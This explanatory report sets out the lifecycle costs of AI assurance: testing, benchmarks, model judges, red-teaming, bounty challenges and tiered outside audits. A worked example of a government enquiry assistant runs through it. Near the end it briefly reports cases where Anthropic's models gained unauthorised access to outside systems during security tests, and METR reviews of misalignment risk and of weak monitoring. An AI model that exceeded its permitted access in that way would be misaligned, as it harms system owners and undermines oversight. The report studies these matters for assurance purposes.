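# The lifecycle cost of assuring and monitoring deployed AI systems

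## What counts as the cost of assuring an AI system?

AI assurance is the work of checking whether an AI system performs acceptably and safely, showing the result to others, and keeping performance at that level for as long as the system runs. It includes testing, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or cause harm, so that its owners can fix the faults), audit, monitoring while the system is in use, response to incidents, and requalification (testing and approving a system again after it, its model or its use has changed). An organisation pays for this in addition to the cost of building the system and the serving cost, which is the computing cost of producing answers in normal use. The lifecycle cost covers everything from first design to withdrawal, whoever pays.

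How much of the lifecycle cost goes on assurance, and whether organisations set aside enough for it, depends heavily on what counts as assurance. Official and academic definitions agree on the core. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes assurance as ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate" how trustworthy an AI system is, and accepts that developers, the organisations using the system or outside firms may do the work. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines it more formally as "the techniques, activities, and processes used to evaluate and assure expected properties" of a system throughout its life.

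Kim and colleagues also separate assurance from audit, a distinction they borrow from business accounting. An audit in their sense examines what a system produces, usually after release, and reports where it breaks a rule. Assurance also examines how people built and run the system, and aims to improve it. Audit is therefore only one part of assurance, and a budget for a yearly audit leaves out the rest. A budget also needs to include incident response, since monitoring achieves little if nobody has time to deal with the faults it finds.

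### An example system

Suppose a public agency runs an enquiry assistant that answers the public's questions about permits, payments and deadlines. It answers from the agency's guidance, using a language model bought from a vendor. The system and all its figures are invented. The assistant cost $1,500,000 to build. It handles 1,000,000 conversations a month at a serving cost of $0.05 each, or $600,000 a year. The agency expects to use it for five years, so serving will cost $3,000,000, bringing the total for build and serving to $4,500,000 for 60 million conversations.

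None of that $4,500,000 is for assurance. The build figure covers design, software and integration, and the five cents cover only producing answers, so neither includes testing before release or monitoring afterwards.

An agency that buys a model avoids the cost of training one but still has to check it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) holds government bodies accountable for meeting its criteria whether they build a system themselves or pay a supplier to do it. The vendor also decides when a purchased model changes, and each change may require requalification.

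### From design to withdrawal

The Australian standard divides a system's life into three phases, which are discover (design, data, train and evaluate), operate (integrate, deploy and monitor) and retire (decommission). Assurance work begins at design, when the agency analyses possible harms, decides how people will oversee the system and chooses the measures for judging it. The standard also requires a cost analysis across all aspects of the system at this stage. In the data stage, staff measure how representative the data are and keep test data separate from training data. During training, they check candidate models for accuracy and bias, which takes less work for the enquiry assistant than for a system built on a model the agency trains itself.

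Most testing before release falls in the evaluate stage. Testers check that the system does what its specification says and that people can control it. They inject faults, run it under stress for extended periods, look for known security weaknesses and try it with a range of real users. The standard requires all of this. It only recommends red-teaming and regression testing (rerunning old tests to see whether a change has broken something that used to work), so an agency that budgeted only for the compulsory items could leave both out.

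The agency rolls the system out in phases and, ideally, has a way to return to the last stable version. After that it must test the system periodically and watch for drift, the loss of performance caused by changes in the data, the users or the world since the system was built. It must also monitor safety, reliability and unintended consequences. If a problem turns up in use, the team may have to go back to the requirements, the data or the model, and then run the tests again.

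The cost of retiring a system is easy to leave out. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), uses a four-phase life cycle that ends with continuous monitoring. Yet agencies had retired three of the 13 systems in GAO's sample by February 2026, one of them before it entered production. (GAO chose the sample for variety, so the proportion is not a reliable estimate for federal AI in general.) Retiring a system involves exporting data, keeping records, moving users to another service and holding the vendor to its obligations.

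### Prevention, appraisal and failure

Manufacturers' scheme for classifying quality costs carries over to AI fairly well. *Cost of Quality (COQ)*, a reference page from the American Society for Quality, divides these costs into four categories. Prevention costs come from avoiding defects through specifications, planning and training. Appraisal costs come from measurement and checking, including audits. Internal failure costs come from defects found before the customer receives the product, and cover rework and the search for the cause. External failure costs come from defects that reach the customer, and cover complaints, repairs and warranty claims.

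For the enquiry assistant, writing acceptance criteria and designing the logs are prevention costs. Testing, red-teaming, audit, monitoring and most requalification are appraisal costs, although a retest after a repair arguably belongs with the failure that made the repair necessary. Fixing a fault before release is an internal failure cost, and incident response is an external failure cost.

Internal and external failures are harder to separate for the enquiry assistant than for a factory product, because a carmaker delivers a car once while the assistant keeps delivering answers. A fault that reviewers discover in the tenth month is an external failure for people who have already acted on wrong advice, and an internal one for people who have yet to ask. The agency can handle this by recording the cost of correcting past answers separately from the cost of repairing the system.

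As a quick test, the trade journal Quality Magazine includes in the scheme any cost that the organisation would not have incurred if quality were perfect. This excludes serving costs, since a perfect assistant would still use computing power. It includes monitoring, although an agency with a perfect assistant would still have to test it to know that it was perfect, and would still have to show the results to its auditors. Part of the cost of assurance is therefore the cost of finding out how well the system works, which better models alone will not remove.

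### A formula for the whole life

The quality scheme sorts money by purpose. A budget also needs categories that add up to the cost of the whole system. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change*, supply a set. Their subject is how to requalify agents, AI systems that take many steps and use tools to complete a task, after a change of model or surroundings, but their formula fits other deployed systems too. For a life of *T* periods it reads:

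Total cost = *F* + the sum, over periods 1 to *T*, of (*M* + *G* + *O* + *N* × *c* + *E*)

*F* is the cost of initial set-up. The other terms recur each period, such as each year. *M* is the cost of labour for maintenance, review and annotation (people labelling examples as good or bad). It includes the future maintenance created by shortcuts in the original build, known as technical debt. *G* is the cost of computing for training and for searching for better configurations. *O* is the fixed cost of operation. *N* × *c* is the cost of serving, which is the number of uses multiplied by the cost of each. *E* is the cost of failure and remediation not already included in another term.

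For the enquiry assistant, *F* starts at $1,500,000, *T* is five years, *N* is 12,000,000 conversations a year and *c* is $0.05. Training costs nothing because the vendor did it. *M*, *O* and *E* don't have values yet.

The formula has no separate term for assurance, whose costs are spread across all the other terms. It also has no term for withdrawing the system, so that cost has to go into the last period. Nor does it name the computing for test runs, which fits best under *G*. The activities are sorted below by both schemes.

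| Activity | Stage | Quality cost | Term in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting acceptance criteria, designing oversight and logs | Design | Prevention | *F* |
| Testing and red-teaming before release | Evaluate | Appraisal | *F* |
| Repairing faults before release | Evaluate | Internal failure | *F* |
| Monitoring software | Monitor | Appraisal | *O* |
| Automatic check on each conversation | Monitor | Appraisal | Grows with *N*, beside serving |
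| Human review of flagged conversations | Monitor | Appraisal | *M* |
| Audits and repeat red-teaming | Monitor | Appraisal | *M* |
| Requalification after a change | Return to evaluate | Appraisal | *M* for labour, *G* for computing |
| Incident response | Monitor | External failure | *E*, less any hours already in *M* |
| Checking records and the replacement service | Decommission | Prevention | *M* in the last period |

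Liu and colleagues require that no cost appear under two headings. In their first example, an organisation that pays a vendor for each call to a model should not also enter an estimated rental for the processors behind those calls, because the price already covers them. In their second, hours of rework counted as labour under *M* should not be counted again under *E* as a cost of failure. The second mistake is easy to make in an assurance budget. If the enquiry assistant gives wrong advice for a week, the people who trace the affected conversations may well be the regular reviewers, whose salaries are already in the budget. Adding the cost of their time from an incident report would then count it twice. An accountant can list the same costs both by purpose and by type of resource, provided only one of the two lists is added up.

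Liu and colleagues propose the formula but have no experiment that measures lifecycle savings. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) gives a more detailed list of costs for single tasks by coding agents, with separate entries for review, security, rework and incidents, and warns that the entries depend on one another. A cheaper model can raise the total if it needs more retries or leaves reviewers more to correct. For the enquiry assistant, saving a cent in *c* might increase *M* or *E*.

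### Fixed costs, bearers and cash

Some assurance costs are fixed, and others grow with use. Suppose the agency spends $120,000 a year on a fixed set of tests. That adds one cent to each conversation at 12 million conversations a year, but ten cents at 1.2 million, which is twice the serving cost. An automatic check at one cent per conversation costs $120,000 a year at the higher volume and $12,000 at the lower. Fixed assurance therefore adds more to the cost of each conversation in a small deployment, while the operator of a large one has more reason to worry about the price of each check.

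*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) models a yearly running cost of €450,222 for AI agents in an information system of 500 components. Computing for the models accounts for only €30,222, or 7%. The rest is €270,000 for two full-time staff who govern the system and €150,000 for a platform for logging, policy control and simulated attacks. If use doubled, the total would rise by only about 7%, provided the same staff and platform could handle it. That condition matters because the organisation would have to hire more staff if the work outgrew the existing ones. All these figures are assumptions and don't come from a measured deployment.

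The cost of assurance falls on several parties. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) traces the work around hospital AI systems to front-line and administrative staff, technical teams, management and finance, vendors, and regional or regulatory bodies. For a public service, the public also bears costs. A person who misses a payment because the enquiry assistant gave the wrong deadline bears a cost that does not appear in the agency's books. If the agency later compensates that person, the loss moves to the agency, and counting both the loss and the compensation would break the rule against double counting. Vendors' costs can also be counted twice. A vendor tests its model before selling it and presumably recovers the expense in its price, so the agency already pays for some of that testing through the five cents.

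Wang and Wang also distinguish the work that researchers observe, the value of that labour, and the cash that an organisation actually spends. Estimates of assurance cost may differ widely because they measure different things on this list. Suppose researchers observe agency staff spending 100 hours a month checking the assistant's answers. At $50 an hour, that labour is worth $5,000. The agency may spend no extra cash if salaried staff fit the checking in beside their other duties, in which case the real cost is whatever they stopped doing. Likewise, saving an hour of work doesn't reduce a budget unless overtime, staffing or output changes with it. In the 12 groups of hospital deployments that Wang and Wang reviewed, evidence of who did what was much stronger than evidence of what the work was worth, and evidence of its effect on cash was largely missing.

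### Why ordinary accounts do not show it

Most organisations keep accounts by department and type of purchase, but assurance spans several of each. NIST's *Appendix A*, the US standards institute's list of tasks around AI systems, assigns operation and monitoring to a mixed group that includes system operators, subject experts, designers, auditors and compliance staff. Federal guidance summarised by GAO tells agencies to buy AI with teams drawn from IT, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights, law and budgeting, among other fields. In the agency with the enquiry assistant, a red-teaming exercise would probably sit in the security budget, advice on a complaint in the legal budget, and a rerun of the tests in the engineering budget, so nobody would see the total even though each entry was correct.

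Wang and Wang argue that when monitoring is counted as general IT overhead, managers cannot tell whether existing staff can take it on without neglecting other work. They cite interviews with 21 experts who described a "responsibility vacuum" in health care, where monitoring was fragmented, uneven and undervalued. The way a calculation is set out can also obscure costs. The €450,222 in the AAM/5C model includes the staff who govern the agents, but the model deducts the cost of people supervising the agents from the savings instead, and it omits the cost of building the system. Officials on a US Army AI programme told GAO that government buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the infrastructure it will need over the years.

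Firms find quality costs hard to understand and track even where no AI is involved. ASQ cites a 2025 survey in which only 31% of respondents felt they fully understood how these costs affected their organisation's finances. An agency could give each assurance activity its own code and ask staff in every department to book their hours to it, but this also takes time. Quality managers whose organisations do not track quality costs cite reasons including the time and expense of tracking, weak management support and a lack of basic cost data.

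## What does it cost to test a system before release and after each change?

Evaluating a system means running it on chosen tasks and scoring the results. The price of one evaluation follows from a short formula:

Cost of one evaluation = tasks × repeats × (cost of a run + cost of scoring it)

A run here is one attempt at one task. Testing costs also include the wages of the people who write the tests and replace outdated ones.

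The yearly bill also depends on how often an organisation tests. The developers of Pythia, a family of language models for research, released 154 successive versions of each of 16 models. The EvalEval Coalition's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Hugging Face, 2026) cites a warning that testing every such version may cost more than training the models. An agency that buys its model has far fewer versions to test, but it may not know when a new one arrives. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice, so an agency that tests only after announced changes would miss these replacements.

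### What published benchmarks cost

A benchmark is a published set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Early benchmarks for language models consisted mostly of questions that a model could answer in one step, but running them could still be expensive. HELM, which Stanford University researchers released in 2022, tested 30 models on 42 scenarios. According to Hugging Face, testing each commercial model cost $85 to $10,926 in fees, and testing each open model took 540 to 4,200 hours of processor time. The whole evaluation cost roughly $100,000.

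Agents use more computing per task, because each run can involve many calls to the model and to outside tools. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They paid about $40,000, or $1.84 a run on average. One pass through GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web searches and reasoning, cost up to $2,829, or about $17 a question. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 per agent.

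| Benchmark | What one evaluation covers | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One model, 42 scenarios | $85–$10,926 in fees |
| TAU-bench Airline | One agent, 50 customer-service tasks | $0.31–$180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent, 50 software faults | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent, 165 questions | $7.80–$2,829 |
| PaperBench | One agent, 20 papers | about $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models, nine benchmarks | about $40,000 |

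The ranges are wide partly because models differ in price and partly because of the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to retry. Hugging Face reports that Exgentic spent $22,000 comparing agent set-ups and found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports costs from $0.08 to $32 a task on a single coding benchmark.

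Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better result. According to Hugging Face, one agent cost $2,828 to run on GAIA and answered 28.5% of the questions correctly. The leading GAIA agent on the website of Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* answered 74.5% correctly for $178.20.

Some of these costs are too high because the leaderboard's software counted certain calls to the models twice. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) checked the logs of 134 evaluations and found that the software had exactly doubled the usage in 70 of them and counted it correctly in 46. Recorded costs were 36.5% too high overall. If the same excess applied to the full $40,000, the true figure would be about $29,000, but Liu left out some benchmarks, including GAIA. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the error but had not recalculated the costs as of early November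 2026. Hugging Face describes a total of $46,000 in Ndzomga's paper as an independent reproduction, but Ndzomga took the costs from the leaderboard's own records, so the agreement between the two totals can't rule out double counting.

### Who does the scoring

A computer can check a number or a piece of code for almost nothing, but an answer in ordinary prose needs a person or a model judge, which is a language model that scores another model's output. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts a human judgement at $5 and a model's at one cent or less, and uses this gap to explain why developers turned to model judges. At those prices, 10,000 judgements cost $50,000 from people and at most $100 from a model. Specialists cost more. *Metric Match* (2026) gives a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

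The cost of using a model judge is easy to estimate in advance. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, multiplies the number of test items by the judge calls per item, the tokens per call (the word fragments by which vendors bill) and the price per token, with an allowance for retries. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) does a similar calculation for systems that answer questions from an organisation's own documents. A typical call sends the judge 3,000 tokens at $3 per million and returns 400 at $12 per million, for a total of about 1.4 cents. Scoring 469 turns of conversation would cost about $6.60.

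Judges cost much more when the work they score is long or the judge is a stronger model. Scoring one PaperBench paper costs $66 with OpenAI's o3-mini as judge and about $830 with its larger o1. With o1, scoring all 20 papers would cost $16,600, about twice the $8,000 in fees for the agent's own work.

A cheap model can be unreliable as a judge. *The RAT* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge of question answering and found that it often passed answers it should have failed. Adding large numbers of its verdicts to 200 human-scored examples gave little extra information and could not replace even a modest amount of further human scoring. The result applies to one judge and one set-up, but it is a good reason to have people score a sample before trusting a model with the rest. At $5 per judgement, a sample of 200 would cost $1,000.

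Long agent runs are also hard for people to score. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes transcripts too large for experts to review consistently.

### Shorter tests

Researchers have made tests with one-step answers much cheaper by dropping most of the questions. One project cut the computing needed to run HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another reduced MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. These cuts work because thousands of the questions measure much the same thing, and models tend to differ on only a small share of them.

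Agent benchmarks can't be shortened as much. Most have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, each task takes many steps, and the outcome varies with the scaffold as well as the model. Ndzomga's method keeps only tasks with a pass rate of 30% to 70% in earlier attempts. The reasoning is that the information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, 0.09 when *p* is 0.9, and zero when every agent passes. On the seven benchmarks with enough tasks in the middle range, the filter removed 44% to 70% of tasks. That makes an evaluation 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper, though Hugging Face gives the range as 2 to 3.5 times.

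The shortened tests were much better at ranking agents than at predicting their scores. With the best selection method for each benchmark, they put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, even when the agents used a scaffold that was new to the test. The fit between predicted and actual scores (R², where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.90 to 0.65 when the scaffold was new.

A ranking may be enough for an agency choosing between two vendors. But to decide on a release, the agency needs to know how often the system fails, and Ndzomga advises against the method where absolute claims matter. The filter also discards tasks that most agents pass, and most agents should pass nearly all of an enquiry assistant's tasks. If an update broke the answer about a standard permit fee, the filter could well have discarded the question that would have revealed the error. There is also an upfront cost, because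 the filter needs results from at least five to ten agents on the full benchmark before it can select any tasks.

### Repeats

An agent given the same task twice may succeed once and fail once. Kapoor and colleagues generally ran each combination of model, agent and benchmark only once, so luck plays some part in their scores. Running everything eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, or to about $234,000 if the excess that Liu measured holds throughout.

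Hugging Face uses TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, to show why tests need repeating. An agent's success rate on it can fall from 60% on one attempt to 25% when a task counts only if the agent passes it all eight times. If the agent had the same 60% chance on every task, it would pass fewer than 2% of tasks all eight times (0.6^8 = 0.017). It must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and erratic on others, which a single run cannot reveal. This matters for a public service, where two people who ask the same question should both get the right answer. Princeton University has stopped adding new models to the leaderboard while its team works on measuring reliability.

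### Limits on computing

An agent test also needs a limit on how much computing the agent may use. A low limit saves money but can make the agent look weaker than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *More compute, more capability* (2026) that about 8% of the tasks in its cybersecurity tests were solved only when agents could use at least 10 million tokens. On one long simulated attack, no model could finish with fewer than 30 million.

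The effect of a higher token limit on scores depends heavily on the subject. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 12 models far more computing than usual on seven benchmarks. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, with wide variation between models. Raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. Scores on a coding benchmark that already had a generous limit rose just as little. Newer models usually made better use of the extra tokens, so a limit left unchanged for years will understate each new model's ability by more.

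For routine tests, the sensible computing limit is the one used in the live service, since the public will never see what the system could do with ten times as much. Tests for misuse need a higher limit, because an attacker may keep trying for much longer than an ordinary user. Raising the limit tenfold can make each run cost up to ten times as much.

Vendors also let buyers choose how much computation a model uses on each answer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, paid $3.76 a task to test Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest setting. At the next setting down, the cost fell to $2.72 a task and the score fell from 66 to 65. The highest setting used 11 times as many output tokens as the lowest.

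### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a system passes every one of *n* trials. Its failure rate may still be above zero, since rare failures can easily escape a small test. To find how high the rate could plausibly be, take the failure rate *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If *n* trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

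To show a failure rate under 1 in 1,000, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. These cost $450 at $0.15 each and $30,000 at $10 each, which long agent tasks can easily reach. Showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, so a rate under 1 in 10,000 would cost $4,500 or $300,000 to show. Even 1 in 1,000 is a modest standard for a busy service, since it would allow 12,000 failures across the enquiry assistant's 12 million conversations a year.

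The rule assumes that no trial fails. With one failure, supporting the same claim takes about 4,700 trials. The rule also assumes that the scoring catches every failure. If the judge detects only half of them, the number of clean trials needed rises from 3,000 to 6,000, and the extra trials may cost more than a better judge.

The trials must also be independent and resemble what users actually ask. Running one scenario 3,000 times shows how dependable the system is on that scenario, but almost nothing about how it will handle other questions from the public. Repeats and new scenarios both add to the cost in the formula.

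### How a deployer's own tests differ

Most published figures come from research benchmarks, which compare many models on the same fixed tasks. An organisation with a live system has to test one product repeatedly as its documents, instructions and model change. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue that organisations should evaluate such systems continually to keep them under control, and that one-off scores on fixed benchmarks are poorly suited to this.

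The organisation also has to supply its own questions and correct answers. Kapoor and colleagues say that before their shared software existed, setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week, even when the tasks were already written. For the enquiry assistant, staff who know the rules must decide what a good answer to each question contains, and update those criteria whenever a fee or deadline changes. They must also make sure that bad answers fail. According to Hugging Face, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in the original version of TAU-bench's airline test.

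Faults in the test software take up staff time as well. Liu found that the leaderboard had scored only 51% of one general-purpose agent's airline conversations and recorded the rest as failures, because the agent ended them in a way that did not trigger scoring. Once Liu scored the remaining conversations, a 13-point gap between this agent and a specialised one disappeared. It would be worse for a deployer if the software recorded unscored conversations as passes, because 3,000 clean trials might then include hundreds that nobody had checked.

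Updating a test can make old and new results impossible to compare. The maintainers of TAU-bench's successor revised the scoring criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 old conversations, 77 verdicts changed and the models' scores shifted by −7 to +2.5 points. An agency that updates its tests should keep the old conversations and score them again, so that it can tell whether a change in score came from the assistant or from the test.

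Published costs for a deployer's own tests tend to cover only part of the work. The $6.60 in *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* covers only scoring, not running the system or paying the staff who prepare the cases. The closest comparison for the running cost is probably the airline customer-service benchmark, for which Ndzomga gives a median of $0.44 a task. That figure may include some of the leaderboard's double counting.

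### The enquiry assistant's testing line

All the figures for the enquiry assistant are again invented. The agency writes 500 scenarios, each a conversation of five turns, and a second language model plays the member of the public. One run costs $0.15. Of this, $0.05 is the normal serving cost, $0.07 pays for a judge at 1.4 cents a turn, and $0.03 pays for the simulated user. With eight repeats:

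500 scenarios × 8 repeats × $0.15 = $600 per evaluation

The agency runs 60 evaluations a year, one each week and eight more around larger changes. Staff spend the equivalent of half a full-time job writing scenarios, correcting expected answers, checking samples of the judge's verdicts and maintaining the software.

| Item | Yearly cost (invented) |
|---|---|
| 60 evaluations at $600 | $36,000 |
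| Half a post for test upkeep | $90,000 |
| Total | $126,000 |

This equals about 21% of the yearly serving cost, or one cent per conversation. The first year's sum includes testing before release, but not expert red-teaming or the staff time for requalifying the assistant after a change. In the lifecycle formula, the $36,000 belongs under *G* (computing) and the $90,000 under *M* (labour).

Human scoring would be too expensive at this scale. Even with only one $5 judgement per conversation, scoring alone would cost $20,000 per evaluation, or $1.2 million a year. The price of a run also affects the total. At the airline benchmark's $0.44 a run, the annual computing cost would rise to $105,600 and the total to $195,600. At $10 a run, a plausible price for a complex agent, computing for the same schedule would cost $2.4 million a year, and the agency would have to test less often or with fewer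 repeats.

Cheaper models would help only a little. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. A 13-fold fall would cut the $36,000 to about $2,800, but the total would still be about $92,800 because the half post would cost the same.

The labour of writing scenarios also limits how much the tests can show. If all 4,000 runs in an evaluation were clean, the agency could be confident that the assistant handles those 500 scenarios well. But the runs provide only 500 independent trials of what the public might ask, so by the rule of three the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 72,000 failed conversations a year. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 different scenarios. Running each of them once costs $450, but writing the extra 2,500 at 15 minutes each would take 625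 hours, or about $62,500 at the $100 an hour that the half post implies.

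## What do red-teaming and outside audits cost?

The 500 scenarios in the enquiry assistant's test set cover questions that its staff expect. Red-teamers look for failures that nobody thought to write a scenario for, which takes more judgement and more expensive people. The cost of one exercise is roughly:

Expert days × day rate + access and tools + analysis + repair + retesting

The amount of expert time depends on how many kinds of expertise the exercise needs. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* for a mixed team, in which engineers look for weaknesses in the model, policy specialists for conflicts with regulation, ethicists for clashes of values, and subject specialists for real-world effects. They cite research showing that most testing covers only English, and that employees who act as red-teamers often know little about law, ethics or other cultures.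 For the enquiry assistant, the team might include a lawyer, someone who normally answers the agency's phones, and speakers of the main local languages.

Access costs more when the testers come from outside. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what outside assessors need from the developer of a frontier system, one of the most capable general-purpose systems. They need generous usage limits, enough computing to repeat tests, and help from the developer's technical staff. They may also need a version of the system without safeguards, to see what could happen if the safeguards failed. To protect its secrets, the developer may have to lend them monitored computers or provide a secure workspace on its premises.

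Analysis means working out which failures are real, how serious they are and what caused them. Red-team testers deliberately look for the worst cases, so the number of faults they find is not a failure rate. The rule of three therefore does not apply, and the agency still needs its ordinary tests.

Fixing the faults that red-teaming finds can easily cost more than finding them. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each fault, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix has not caused a new problem. Without these steps, they argue, red-teaming is only for show. They do not expect an organisation to fix everything, so the cost of repairs depends partly on how much risk its managers accept.

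### Hours, bounties and budgets

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to defeat a prototype of one set of safeguards. The company offered them rewards of up to $15,000. In a later public challenge, participants spent about 3,700 hours, and it paid the winners $55,000 in total.

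That works out at about $15 an hour. At $2,000 a day, the rate assumed below for the enquiry assistant, 3,700 hours of expert time would cost $925,000. Bounties are cheap because most participants earn nothing, but the organiser still pays staff to run the challenge and read the submissions. The organiser also has less control over where people look than it would with a hired team.

Public evaluators' budgets also give some indication of the cost. Brundage and colleagues put the annual funding of the UK's AI Security Institute at £66 million, with more than 100 technical staff. That is up to £660,000 per technical employee, but the money also pays for computing and the institute's other work, so the figure is not a salary or the price of an audit. Private evaluators are much smaller. METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, has roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research has 15 to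 20. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on frontier safety evaluation at specialised nonprofits and government-backed institutes.

### What automation makes cheaper

Software can repeat known attacks after every update for little more than the cost of computing. Majumdar and colleagues think organisations could structure and automate much of what they now call red-teaming. People still have to imagine new kinds of failure and decide whether a strange answer would harm anyone.

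Automated tools can also search far more material than people could read. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. A first-stage scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million (1.9%) to a Claude model for review. At 1.4 cents per review, the price of a typical call to a model judge, reviewing those 9.2 million would cost about $129,000, compared with $6.7 million for the full set. Human judgements at $5 each would cost $46 million for the 9.2 million alone. These sums are illustrative, and long transcripts would cost more to review.

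The wide scan followed a narrower one that had missed an incident. Anthropic had first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents. In August 2026, while assembling files to share with METR for an outside review, it came across transcripts with internet access that the agent had overlooked, and these contained a fourth. The wide scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

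### Four levels of outside audit

Beyond red-teaming, an audit of a frontier developer checks whether the company's safety claims are true and whether it follows its own rules. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
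| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal records, partial access to the workings of key systems, interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
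| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; inspections, several independent teams, checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

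Brundage and colleagues estimated these figures "loosely", with "very high uncertainty", and did not break them down into wages, computing and the audited company's staff time. They estimated costs for the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, before any audits had been done at those levels. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought the necessary methods might be ready in early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4 if large investments began soon. They expect automation and reuse of equipment to reduce costs, but greater spending on computing for audits could cancel the saving.

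Audits also need repeating, because their findings can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend deep reviews once or twice a year for things that change slowly, such as governance, further reviews after major releases or incidents, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. A developer that bought an AAL-1 audit for each of four releases a year would pay $1.2 million to $2.4 million a year, which is more than the starting price of AAL-2.

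Cheap audits also risk what the paper calls an abstraction error, in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the whole from a correct finding about one part. For example, a company may control its flagship product well but not an internal model with wider permissions, or a model that is safe by itself may cause harm once it has access to tools. A buyer such as the agency faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because an audit of the vendor's model shows little about how the model behaves with the agency's documents and instructions.

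### What a reviewer can establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic in late 2026 show how much conclusions depend on access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

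Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because of its safeguards or alignment training. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also read the internal version, where examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

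A review of this kind can establish whether a company's conclusion follows from the evidence it presents, but not whether that evidence is complete, because the reviewers can't independently rerun the tests or look for what the report leaves out.

METR had much more access for two documents it published on November 5. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. The greater access allowed METR to question a specific judgement as well as the general quality of the argument.

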